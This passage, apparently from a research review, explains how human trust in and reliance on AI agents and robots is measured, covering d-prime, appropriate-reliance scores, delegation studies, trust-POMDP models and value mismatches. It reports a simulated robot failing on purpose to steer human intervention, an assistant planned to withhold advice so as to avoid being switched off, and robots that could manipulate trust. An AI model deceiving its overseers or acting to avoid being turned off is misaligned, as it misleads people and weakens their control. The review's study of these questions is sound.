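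The size of a bet is also hard to interpret. If a correct judgement wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, someone with a probability p of being right gains, on average, (2p − 1) times the stake. That is positive whenever p is above one half, so a person who cared only about the average payout would bet the full 10 cents whether they thought their judgement was 55% or 95% likely to be right. Bets of 5 or 7 cents therefore reflect caution about losing money as well as belief.

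Decision and response times are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a short time can indicate trust in one situation and a long time in another. Researchers take a quick decision to accept a recommendation as a sign of trust, but they also take a slow response to an alarm as a sign of trust when the automation was handling the task, on the theory that the person had stopped paying attention. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports mixed evidence for the alarm measure and notes that some researchers advise caution in using it.

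Checking is a more direct sign of doubt. Researchers log how often people open the source document, rerun the calculation or look at the raw sensor feed before accepting the agent's output. Checking often has no downside in a laboratory, so some experimenters add one, such as a 30-second delay for each check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recorded separately whether participants used an AI system's advice, its explanations and the underlying evidence. People who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the system less, while those who used the explanations more tended to report relying on it more. A log that counted the use of either evidence or explanations as "checking" would have hidden this difference.

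Eye trackers can record checks that don't involve a click. The researcher marks the part of the screen or cockpit that shows the agent's work and records how often and how long people look at it, assuming that they look less as they trust the agent more. Glances are only informative about trust at moments when trust is at issue, and a person may also look because the display is interesting.

### Equal intervention rates, unequal judgement

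None of the rates so far takes account of whether the agent should have been stopped. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful, and two people supervise it separately. Lena stops eight harmful actions and two harmless ones, while Marek stops one harmful action and nine harmless ones. Both have an intervention rate of 10%, and because 10% of the actions were harmful, both look perfectly calibrated when only those two percentages are compared.

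Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the person stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they stop. The sensitivity index, d-prime, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 has a z of 0, and 0.8 has a z of about 0.84.

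| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Intervention rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.022 | 2.85 |
| Marek | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Marek's d-prime of zero means that he did not distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, and he would have done as well by stopping every tenth action regardless of what it was. Lena can tell the two kinds of action apart very well.

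The theory assumes that each action seems more or less suspicious to the supervisor, who stops any action that exceeds some threshold. D-prime is the gap between the average suspiciousness of harmful and harmless actions, measured in units of their spread. The threshold can change while d-prime stays the same. If Lena became more nervous and stopped nine harmless actions instead of two, the same d-prime would give her a hit rate of about 0.94 and an intervention rate of 18%, nearly double her previous intervention rate, with no change in her ability to spot harm. If trust affects any part of this model, it is probably the threshold, since a person who trusts the agent more will let more suspicious actions pass before stepping in.

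D-prime needs plenty of data. With only ten harmful actions, one more catch raises the hit rate by ten percentage points. If a supervisor catches all ten, the z-score of the hit rate is infinite, which researchers usually avoid by adding half a case to each count. Someone also has to label every action as harmful or harmless, including those that nobody stopped.

Studies of advice sometimes report the component rates without combining them into an index. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separated trials on which an AI system was right from those on which it was wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference well within chance. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not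 differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart, because following advice more often raises this share whenever most of the advice is right.

### Scoring acceptance and rejection separately

Researchers who study advice account for correctness with their own concept, appropriate reliance. Each decision involves a first answer, advice and a final answer, each of which can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of sorting these combinations.

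Ten of the studies take what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. A wrong final answer counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right. But a person who had already reached the same wrong answer as the advice counts as over-reliant even if they never read it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, drop every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because such cases can't show whom the person relied on. They then calculate two scores from the disagreements:

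relative AI reliance = times the person changed a wrong first answer to the correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct first answer against wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to defer to the AI would score 1 on each. Ten other studies in the review follow this approach. The remaining two keep all eight combinations and label each as beneficial or detrimental, to capture the AI's influence, including when it confirms what people already think.

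Schemmer and colleagues tested their scores on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the system's answer. The system was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong.

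| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

People in the advice-only group switched to the advice on 28.1% of the occasions when switching was a mistake and 29.6% of the occasions when it was right. These similar rates count against Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The 28.1% follows from the self-reliance score because, with only two possible answers, anyone who did not keep a correct first answer must have switched to the wrong advice. With highlighted words, the figures were 30.5% and 38.9%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad. Researchers should always report self-reliance together with the rate of switching to correct advice.

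The scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The intervals around both effects were very wide, from about 1% or less to more than 20%. Still, a single accuracy figure could have hidden these opposite changes.

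A drawback of the method is that people have to give their own answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies in the review. Outside the laboratory, many people ask the AI system first. Recording an answer may make people less willing to change it, in which case these experiments would underestimate how readily people follow an AI system in ordinary use.

### When the parties have no common answer key

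Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and d-prime can only be calculated when the correct answers are known. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly tested such measures on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer, which text and other generative AI output often lacks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral advice, for which there may be no single correct answer. It examines how people choose among AI advisers that match their view in some cases on the recommendation and in others on the underlying values. When someone follows an adviser that shares their conclusion but not their values, researchers can observe the reliance but have no answer key for judging whether it was appropriate.

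Goal mismatch causes a different problem, because the correct choice depends on whose goals are used to score it. In the search for gunmen, a robot whose reward weights mostly favour health recommends waiting for the armoured robot, but a participant in a hurry goes straight in. Scored by the robot's weights, this is under-reliance, because the participant rejected correct advice, but scored by the participant's own weights, it is correct self-reliance. Researchers cannot tell from the behaviour alone which label applies.

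D-prime also depends on whose ranking defines a bad action. Suppose the 100 actions are flight bookings, and ten of them cost the traveller more than necessary and earn the agent's operator a commission. A traveller who stops eight of these ten and two other bookings scores 2.85, the same excellent score as Lena. By the operator's ranking, none of the bookings were bad, so all ten interventions were false alarms and the hit rate is undefined.

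Schemmer and colleagues justify studying appropriate reliance partly on the grounds that AI advisers increasingly share their users' goals. They note that advisers have often had different goals from the people they advised, such as financial advisers who sold whatever earned them the largest bonus, and that the designers of such advisers don't want customers to tell good advice from bad. The premise of shared goals doesn't hold in experiments that deliberately give the adviser and the user different goals.

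Researchers can sometimes still use the scores if they take the participant's own priorities as the standard. They would have to estimate each participant's reward weights beforehand, from choices made without advice, and work out the best action for that participant at every site. The calculation must also include any information the robot has and the participant lacks, or it would count sensible deference to better information as a mistake. Where both options are defensible, as in the farming trial, there is no such standard, and researchers have to measure influence instead, for example by how often people side with a preference assigned to the agent by a coin flip.

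### Delegating before an answer, adopting after it

Most experiments measure either whether people let an agent act without checking it or what they do with its suggestions. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) measured both in the same people, using a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The players formed nine teams. Before each round, each team picked two agents as teammates, knowing them only by their nicknames.

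Each of the 24 games alternated between "tossups" and a second kind of question. On a tossup, anyone could buzz in while the moderator was still reading, but a team that answered early and got it wrong lost points and couldn't answer again. An agent could buzz and answer without its human teammates' approval. They could control it only by muting it between questions, which silenced it for the rest of the game. After the opening of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

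A team that won a tossup earned a three-part "bonus" question. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw both agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Muted agents still made suggestions on bonus questions, so a team could refuse to let an agent speak for it but still take its advice. A single trust rating for that agent would have combined these two judgements.

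The tournament produced 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. Muting paid off for eight of the nine teams, and those eight captured 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained them. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, though, and 73% came too late. The 18% that came too early were early by almost ten questions on average. (Gor and colleagues also state that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which is arithmetically impossible if so many were late.)

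Gor and colleagues read late muting as over-reliance. That seems harsh, because they compared teams with an ideal player who knew in advance which questions each agent would get wrong. Real teams had no reason to mute an agent until they had seen it fail, so some delay was unavoidable.

On the bonus questions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given 59.4%. Teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where they were wrong and help was available, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have been misled. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the larger problem. However, their percentages imply roughly 20 missed corrections and 10 switches to a wrong answer, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

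The error rates were also low partly because, in about half of all cases, the teams had no first answer or little confidence in it. In those cases, they took an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. Accepting a suggestion requires much less trust when a team has no answer than when it firmly believes its own.

How a team treated one agent's suggestion evidently also depended on what the other agent had said. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answers more than 10% of the time. An agent's adoption rate therefore partly reflects the group it works in.

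### What else moves behaviour

Even a well-chosen measure can change while trust stays the same. Return to the developer with a cursor over the stop button. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the agent is about to do damage that would take 100 minutes to repair, and that reading the file to find out would take 20 minutes. The expected loss from carrying on is 5 minutes, so it makes sense to let the agent continue. They should check only if:

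probability of harm × size of harm > cost of checking

If the damage would take 1,000 minutes to repair, the expected loss is 50 minutes and the developer should read the file. If a summary cuts the reading time to two minutes, they should check even in the original case. Throughout, their estimate of the chance that the agent will cause damage stays at one in twenty. An experimenter who raises the stakes or adds a convenient stop button will therefore see more interventions and could easily mistake them for a loss of trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites evidence that people do rely more on themselves when the risk is high.

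Workload affects how much attention operators pay to a machine. They may leave it alone because they are too busy to do otherwise, and there is some evidence that bored operators check it for something to do. Giving one group in a study a second task therefore changes that group's reliance rate regardless of how the agent behaves.

Lee and Moray proposed that people hand control to a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. Two pilots who trust an autopilot equally would then use it differently if one had just lost confidence after a bad landing. In the quiz tournament, the only team that lost points by muting its agents was a strong team that muted them too aggressively. Researchers can ask about self-confidence alongside trust, or record how well people perform alone.

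Measured delegation depends partly on the default setting. The quiz agents could buzz unless someone muted them, so a team that never considered muting them counted as delegating. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that a different control, such as a quick toggle or a voice command, might have produced a different pattern.

Liu and Sinchaisri studied the use of AI advice in an online forecasting game with 69 participants. When the screen showed AI advice from two sources, people used both and gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. When getting advice from a personal AI assistant took an extra step, some participants didn't try to get it, and others tried but failed. A log of only the advice people received would not have distinguished between these two groups.

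## Intervention experiments where human and robot share a goal

The developer's rule for when to read a file, which weighs the likely harm against the effort of checking, also applies to people who supervise robots. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment, first published in 2018, that is simple enough for us to calculate exactly when a person should step in. A robot arm clears a table that holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it carry on or intervenes and moves the object themselves. The experiment is a useful baseline because the human and robot share one score.

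| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes | Intervene if belief in success is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

A dropped bottle does no harm because the person can pick it up, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks. Intervening is safe but earns nothing because the person has to do the work.

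### When it pays to intervene

The last column of the table follows from the rewards. If b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, expressed as a probability, then:

expected reward from letting the robot carry on = b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure

Intervening earns zero, so a person maximising expected reward should intervene when this sum is negative. For the glass, the sum is 3b − 9(1 − b), or 12b − 9, which is negative when b is below 0.75. For the can, it is 6b − 4, which is negative when b is below about 0.67. For a bottle, it is b, which is never negative, so even someone who expects the robot to drop every bottle has no reason to intervene.

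Someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with each object should therefore stop it from taking the glass and let it take the rest, which means intervening one time in five. The same person would never intervene if the table held only bottles and would always intervene if it held only glasses.

### Trust as a hidden variable

Real people don't switch abruptly from intervening to not intervening at 0.75, so Chen and colleagues built a model in which trust affects the chance of an intervention in three steps.

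First, trust is a hidden number on a scale from 1 to 7, which changes after each object:

new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

The values of α and β depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. Next, trust determines the person's belief in success:

b = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ × trust + η))

This formula turns any number into a probability, and γ and η can differ between objects, so a person can have more faith in the robot's grip on a bottle than on a glass. Finally, the same kind of formula turns the expected reward into a choice:

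probability of letting the robot carry on = 1 / (1 + e^−(expected reward))

Suppose γ is 0.8 and η is −3 for both the glass and the bottles (these values are invented). A person whose trust is 4 then has a belief in success of 0.55, and a person whose trust is 6 has a belief of 0.86. Raising trust from 4 to 6 lowers the chance that a person intervenes from 92% to 21% for the glass, but only from 37% to 30% for a bottle.

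With the rewards in the table, the model predicts that even someone certain the robot would succeed would stop it from taking a bottle 27% of the time, because the rewards at stake are so small that the choice is close to random.

The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it infers it from what the person does. If it initially assigns equal probability to trust levels of 4 and 6, and the person stops it from taking the glass, the probability of the lower level rises to 81%. If the person stops it from taking a bottle, the probability rises only to 55%. The robot then plans its remaining moves for the highest total reward, taking into account what each move would reveal about the person's trust and how it would change that trust. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and Chen and colleagues call theirs the trust-POMDP.

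### How much trust adds to the prediction

Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficients from usable data collected online from 222 people. Participants watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, saw what happened, and rated their trust on the four-item version of Muir's questionnaire. In one session the robot always succeeded, and in another it usually failed.

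Trust rose after successes and fell after failures. After interventions it stayed level or fell slightly. People with high trust lost more of it when the robot failed, and people with low trust gained more when it succeeded.

Chen and colleagues then compared their trust model of people's choices with a simpler one, in which belief in success varies between objects but never changes. They compared the models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choices people actually made, so values closer to zero are better. The log-likelihood was −153.37 for the trust model and −156.40 for the simpler one.

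That is a small gain. The model with trust has seven unknown parameters and the simpler one has three, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. Akaike's information criterion, a common correction, in effect subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter. It would subtract 4 units for the four extra parameters, which is more than the 3.03 they add.

Chen and colleagues still take the result as support for including trust, and they attribute the modest fit of both models to large differences between people. The observed intervention rates are better evidence than the log-likelihoods. People intervened less as their trust ratings rose, especially on the glass, where interventions dropped sharply among those who gave the highest rating.

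### Starting with the bottles

Chen and colleagues then tested whether a robot that used the model would do better with new people. They compared it with a robot that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware robot typically started with the bottles and left the glass until last. It estimated trust using the model and people's interventions, without their questionnaire answers.

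Both robots always succeeded, but participants did not know this in advance. Every intervention therefore reduced the team's score, by up to three points for the glass, and a team that never intervened would have earned the maximum of eight points regardless of the order.

Online, 101 people worked with the trust-aware robot and 100 with the other robot. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher, with a Cohen's d of 0.4, and the people in them intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people, ten in each group, worked with a real robot that they could stop by pressing a button. The difference in scores was much larger, with a d of 1.5. Nobody in the trust-aware group intervened on the can, and their intervention rate on the glass was 71% lower.

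With ten people in each group, a 71% drop must mean that interventions on the glass fell from seven to two. The difference is large, but it depends on five people. Chen and colleagues suggest that the online effect was smaller because some participants paid little attention and all of them watched videos.

### Fewer interventions, similar ratings

Average trust ratings rose similarly in the trust-aware robot's group and the other group, with no significant difference between them. If the trust-aware robot worked by building trust, its partners might be expected to report more trust than the other group.

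Chen and colleagues explain this partly by a primacy effect, in which early successes raise trust more than later ones. People who faced the glass first intervened more and so saw fewer successes, which should have limited their trust. But those who let the robot take the glass saw it succeed at the hardest job straight away, and their trust jumped. These jumps offset the effect of the missing successes on the group's average trust.

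Early successes may plausibly affect trust more than later ones, and trust did rise more after them, most clearly for the can and the glass in the laboratory. But the evidence is weak. Only three people in the laboratory's glass-first group let the robot take the glass, so the early rise for that object comes from very few ratings. People also start with lower trust, which leaves more room to rise on a seven-point scale and could look like a primacy effect. Chen and colleagues built a second version of the model that gives early successes more weight. It leads the robot to move the can second instead of fourth, but they fitted it to the 20 laboratory participants and did not test it on anyone new.

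A simpler explanation doesn't require a primacy effect. Suppose trust in both groups rises from 4.5 before the first object to 6 before the last. The two averages are identical, but one group decides about the glass when its trust is 4.5 and the other when its trust is 6. The trust-aware robot could therefore reduce interventions by attempting the glass when trust is higher, without raising average trust. On this account, ratings and behaviour do not conflict. Because people decide about the glass at one point in the session, their decision should be compared with the last rating before it, not with the session's average.

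Neither explanation proves that trust caused the change. When the glass came last, participants had usually watched the robot remove four objects safely, and they may have grown used to not intervening. Researchers could separate habit from trust by telling some participants about the robot's perfect record before the first object and seeing whether they let it take the glass.

### When more trust makes things worse

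In these tests the robot never failed, so more trust was always better. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person ought to intervene.

They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 so that a deliberate failure would lose little reward. The robot that maximised the team's score moved the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person didn't intervene, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. A robot that maximised trust reached for the glass first, because people are most likely to intervene at the start, and an intervention would prevent a failure that would damage trust.

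Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the score-maximising robot averaged −1.33 points and the trust-maximising robot −1.67. The gap is small (d = 0.1), but statistically significant because there were so many runs. The simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the result follows from the model and is not a finding about real people. It does show that, within the model, the robot may have to behave differently to maximise trust than to maximise performance.

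Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, yet its deliberate failures mislead them about its skill with bottles. The deception is meant to raise the shared score, but a participant who found out might reasonably trust the robot less, for reasons that Muir's questionnaire barely covers.

### A robot that asks for help

A robot can also prevent interventions by asking for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. Some objects were easy to reach and others had obstacles in the way. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 when it failed. It earned nothing when the student interrupted the robot, and 1 point when the student picked up an object at the robot's request.

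By the same calculation as for the glass, interrupting is worthwhile only if the person thinks the robot's chance of success is below 4/7, or about 57%. The robot succeeded on 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones, so a supervisor who knew these rates would never have interrupted.

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model with two levels of trust to the behaviour of 33 people over 71 trials each. People let the robot carry on in 94% of hard trials when trust was high and 43% when it was low. On easy trials, the figures were 100% and 97%. As with the wine glass, trust mattered mainly when the task was risky.

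The gap between 94% and 43% is partly circular, because the researchers fitted the model's two hidden states to explain when people intervened, then named them high and low trust. They didn't use trust ratings to fit the model. As an independent check, participants answered a single question about trust on an 11-point scale each time the robot cleared a shelf. The model's typical estimate of trust rose with these ratings. Mangalindan and colleagues call the estimates and ratings "isomorphic", meaning that they have the same structure. This is too strong, because the estimates varied widely at middling ratings and nobody gave any of the three lowest ratings.

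In the model, a success on an easy trial never restored low trust, while a success on a hard one restored it 64% of the time (±27 percentage points). This does not necessarily count against starting with the bottles, because the people at the table were mostly meeting the robot for the first time, whereas low trust in the grocery task usually followed a failure. A few easy successes may reassure a newcomer but not someone who has just watched the robot crash into a shelf. The model also has only two levels of trust, so it cannot represent a small gain.

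In a second experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, the robot asked for help on hard trials unless it estimated the chance of high trust at above 73%. The median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. This time trust questionnaire scores were also higher, averaging 50.7 after the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after the other one. The result may differ from the table-clearing study's because people can see a robot asking for help and take it as a sign of caution, but they learn nothing about its judgement from a change in the order of objects.

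Some of the gain in score comes from how points are awarded. The person does the same work whether the robot asks or they interrupt, but the team earns a point only if the robot asks. If interruptions also earned a point, the robot would do better on any single trial by trying first and letting the person interrupt.

### The best-scoring partner and the preferred one

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people prefer the partner that helps them score most. In their game, a person and an AI agent catch moving targets of different values and add their points together. Each of the 287 participants played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, first with at most 5 targets on the screen at once and then with at most 15, or in the reverse order. After each pair of rounds, they rated both agents and chose the one they preferred.

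| Agent | Strategy | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the most valuable route and ignores what the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, but also keeps to the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, but also pauses between targets about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
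| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With 5 targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent, which participants liked least. With 15 targets, teams scored about as well with the Ignorant agent as with the Omit agent, which participants chose far more often. Consideration for the person therefore reduced team scores little, if at all.

Mayer and colleagues found that neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect on which agent people chose. People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and when targets were scarce, they disliked agents that took targets people were already chasing. Measures of play like these predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings predicted more than 80%, but this comparison favours ratings because participants gave them immediately before choosing.

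None of the eight rating questions asked about trust, and participants could not stop or overrule the agent. The study therefore measures preference, not trust or reliance. Still, ratings of the agent's competence did not clearly predict participants' choices, so a questionnaire about reliability could easily have missed what mattered most to them.

A study using the card game Hanabi had similar results. Players cannot see their own cards and must cooperate through a limited number of hints. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with various AI agents. The team's final score only weakly predicted how people felt about their partner. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were and how often it made moves that looked plainly good or bad, such as discarding a card known to be playable.

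People's preference for an agent matters in practice once they can switch it off. In an experiment in *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026), people made decisions with an AI assistant that offered unprompted advice, which they could turn off and on at any time. They turned the advice off when it seemed irrelevant and were slow to turn it back on, even when it would clearly have helped. Like Chen and colleagues, Mayer uses a POMDP to plan when the assistant should give advice and when it should withhold it to avoid being switched off.

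### What a shared goal leaves out

Chen and colleagues state as their main assumption that the human and the robot have the same measure of success, so trust will depend mainly on whether the robot seems able to do the job. Mayer and colleagues also gave the person and the agent a shared goal, which was to get the highest team score.

Participants did not always feel that the agent shared their goal. One said that an agent in the target game "felt like it was competing against me", although all its points went to the team. The players evidently cared about making a fair contribution of their own, which was not part of the official goal. Giving both partners the same score to maximise does not guarantee that the human wants nothing else or believes that the agent is on their side.

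Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, dropped the assumption that human and robot share a goal. They asked 400 people whether to let a simulated drone choose where to go or give up points to steer it themselves, and warned them that the drone might not share their goals. The drones varied in skill and in how much risk they took. Participants' estimates of the drone's skill and intentions both correlated strongly with their overall trust. But overall trust was not enough to predict whether they would delegate, because their estimates of skill and intention also mattered.

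Xie and colleagues also told half the participants that another person was flying the drone, although the same software made the choices. These participants reported significantly more trust but did not consistently delegate more.

The trust-POMDP doesn't represent doubts about the robot's intentions. Suppose the robot could lift the wine glass perfectly but was going to put it in the recycling, and the person wanted to keep it. The person would intervene even if they were certain that the robot wouldn't drop it. The model would treat this as low trust in the robot's grip, and the robot would try to increase that trust by moving a few more bottles.

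## Experiments where the agent's priorities differ from the human's

A person who wants to keep a wine glass will stop the robot from recycling it, even if the robot has moved many bottles safely. Bhat and colleagues studied this kind of disagreement by giving the human and the robot separate priorities in their simulated search for gunmen. Participants play a soldier, and at each site a drone reports the probability that a gunman is inside. The robot then recommends either going straight in or waiting for the armoured robot. Waiting takes about 15 seconds, and a soldier who meets a gunman without protection loses 5 points of health.

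### Two sets of weights

In this task, the human and the robot use the same reward formula, which subtracts weighted losses of health and time, but each has its own weights.

A person's two weights add up to 1, so the health weight alone describes their priorities. Waiting is the better choice when:

probability of a gunman > (time weight × cost of delay) / (health weight × cost of injury)

Suppose an injury is a loss of 2 units and a delay is a loss of 1 (these numbers are only for illustration). A person with a health weight of 0.8 wants protection whenever the probability of a threat is above 0.2/1.6, or 12.5%. A robot with a health weight of 0.5 recommends it only above 0.5/1, or 50%. At a site with a 30% threat, the person wants protection but the robot doesn't recommend it. By the person's weights, going in without protection has an expected loss of 0.48 and waiting for protection has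 a loss of 0.2. By the robot's weights, the losses are 0.3 and 0.5.

At a 5% threat, the human and the agent would both go in, and at 80% both would wait. The same difference in priorities can therefore cause constant conflict or none at all, depending on which sites the researcher includes.

The relative penalties for injury and delay matter just as much. The simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* makes them equal, which moves the person's threshold to 25% and the robot's to 100%. Under its own weights, the robot never does better by recommending protection, even when a gunman is almost certainly inside.

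### How the model updates trust

Bhat and colleagues represent trust as a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution. Two running totals, α and β, determine the shape of this distribution. A successful recommendation adds a fixed amount to α, a failure adds a fixed amount to β, and:

average trust = α / (α + β)

The starting totals and the amounts added after each success or failure differ from person to person. Suppose someone starts with α = 4 and β = 2, for an average trust of 0.67, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 2 to β. One success raises average trust to 5/7, or 0.71, and one failure lowers it to 4/8, or 0.5. If the totals had already reached 40 and 20, the same failure would lower it only to 0.65. Early events therefore change trust more than later ones, as in the primacy effect that Chen and colleagues proposed for the table-clearing robot.

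A recommendation counts as a success if the recommended action gives the human at least as much reward as the alternative, by the human's own weights. The simulated people in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* judge this by what they find at the site, regardless of how likely it was. For people who would want protection if they knew a gunman was there, advice to wait succeeds if there is a gunman and fails if the site is empty, and the reverse is true of advice to go in.

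This rule can favour a robot whose priorities differ from the person's. At a 30% threat, a robot that shares a cautious person's weights recommends waiting, but 70% of the time the site is empty and the model counts the advice as a failure. A bolder robot recommends going in, and the model counts its advice as a success 70% of the time. Similarly, in the simulation, trust was generally low when human and robot were both extremely cautious, because the robot's good advice often looked like wasted time.

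The rule also largely explains the simulation's main result, that a mismatch damages trust mostly when threats are common. A robot that always recommends going in succeeds at 70% of sites if 30% contain a gunman, but at only 30% if 70% do. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* concludes that aligned values are necessary for trust only when risks are high. That may be true of people, but the simulation was almost certain to produce this result.

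### What agreement reveals about trust

The model also predicts whether a person will follow a recommendation:

probability of following = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is trust and q is the probability that the person would choose the recommended action on their own judgement. In effect, the person accepts the advice outright with probability t and otherwise decides for themselves. The value of q depends on how much better or worse the recommended action is by the person's own weights:

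q = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ × advantage of the recommended action))

κ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When κ is zero, they choose at random. If κ is set to 5 for illustration, the cautious person from the earlier example has a q of 0.2 when the robot recommends going in at a 30% threat, and a q of 0.9 when it recommends waiting at a 40% threat.

| | Agreement if trust is 0.2 | Agreement if trust is 0.53 | Agreement if trust is 0.8 |
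|---|---|---|---|
| Person would seldom choose the action anyway (q = 0.2) | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Person would usually choose it anyway (q = 0.9) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

When the robot recommends what the person already wants, quadrupling trust raises agreement from 92% to 98%. That is about two sites in a 40-site mission, which is hard to distinguish from chance. When the robot recommends something the person would rarely choose, the same change in trust more than doubles agreement.

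A researcher could try to correct for this by solving the rule for trust:

t = (agreement − q) / (1 − q)

When the human and robot share goals, the correction is sensitive to small errors in q, the probability that the person would have made the same choice alone. With agreement at 95%, estimated trust is 0.5 if q is 0.9 but 0.38 if q is 0.92. With agreement at 62%, raising q from 0.2 to 0.22 lowers the estimate by only about 0.01. Behaviour is therefore a more precise measure of trust when the human and robot have different goals, provided the researcher has a good idea of what the person would have done alone.

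All of this assumes that people who don't trust the robot fall back on their own judgement. An earlier reverse-psychology model assumed that they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that a robot that planned with the earlier model could "manipulate" trust unless its designers explicitly rewarded it for gaining trust. They say that the newer model removes this problem as long as the human and robot have the same values.

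### Learning the person's weights

The robot can use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a person's weights from their choices. It assigns a probability to each possible health weight and uses the choice rule to update these probabilities after every site.

Suppose the robot treats weights of 0.8 and 0.5 as equally likely and recommends going in at a 30% threat. If the person waits instead, the probability of the higher weight rises to 75%. If the person goes in, and their trust is 0.53, the probability of the lower weight rises only to 58%, because someone with the higher, more cautious weight might also have gone in out of trust. At a trust of 0.9 it would rise only to 51%, so the robot learns less about a mismatch in priorities from the choices of people who trust it more.

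Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the robot:

- The non-learner assumes that the person shares its weights. It therefore expects to gain trust from advice that the person may consider bad.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the person's weights and uses them to predict trust and choices, but still pursues its own priorities.
- The adaptive learner adopts the estimated weights as its own.

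The non-adaptive learner should earn more trust than the non-learner if learning about the person is enough. If the robot must also act on what it learns, only the adaptive learner should earn more trust than the non-learner.

### Two experiments with students

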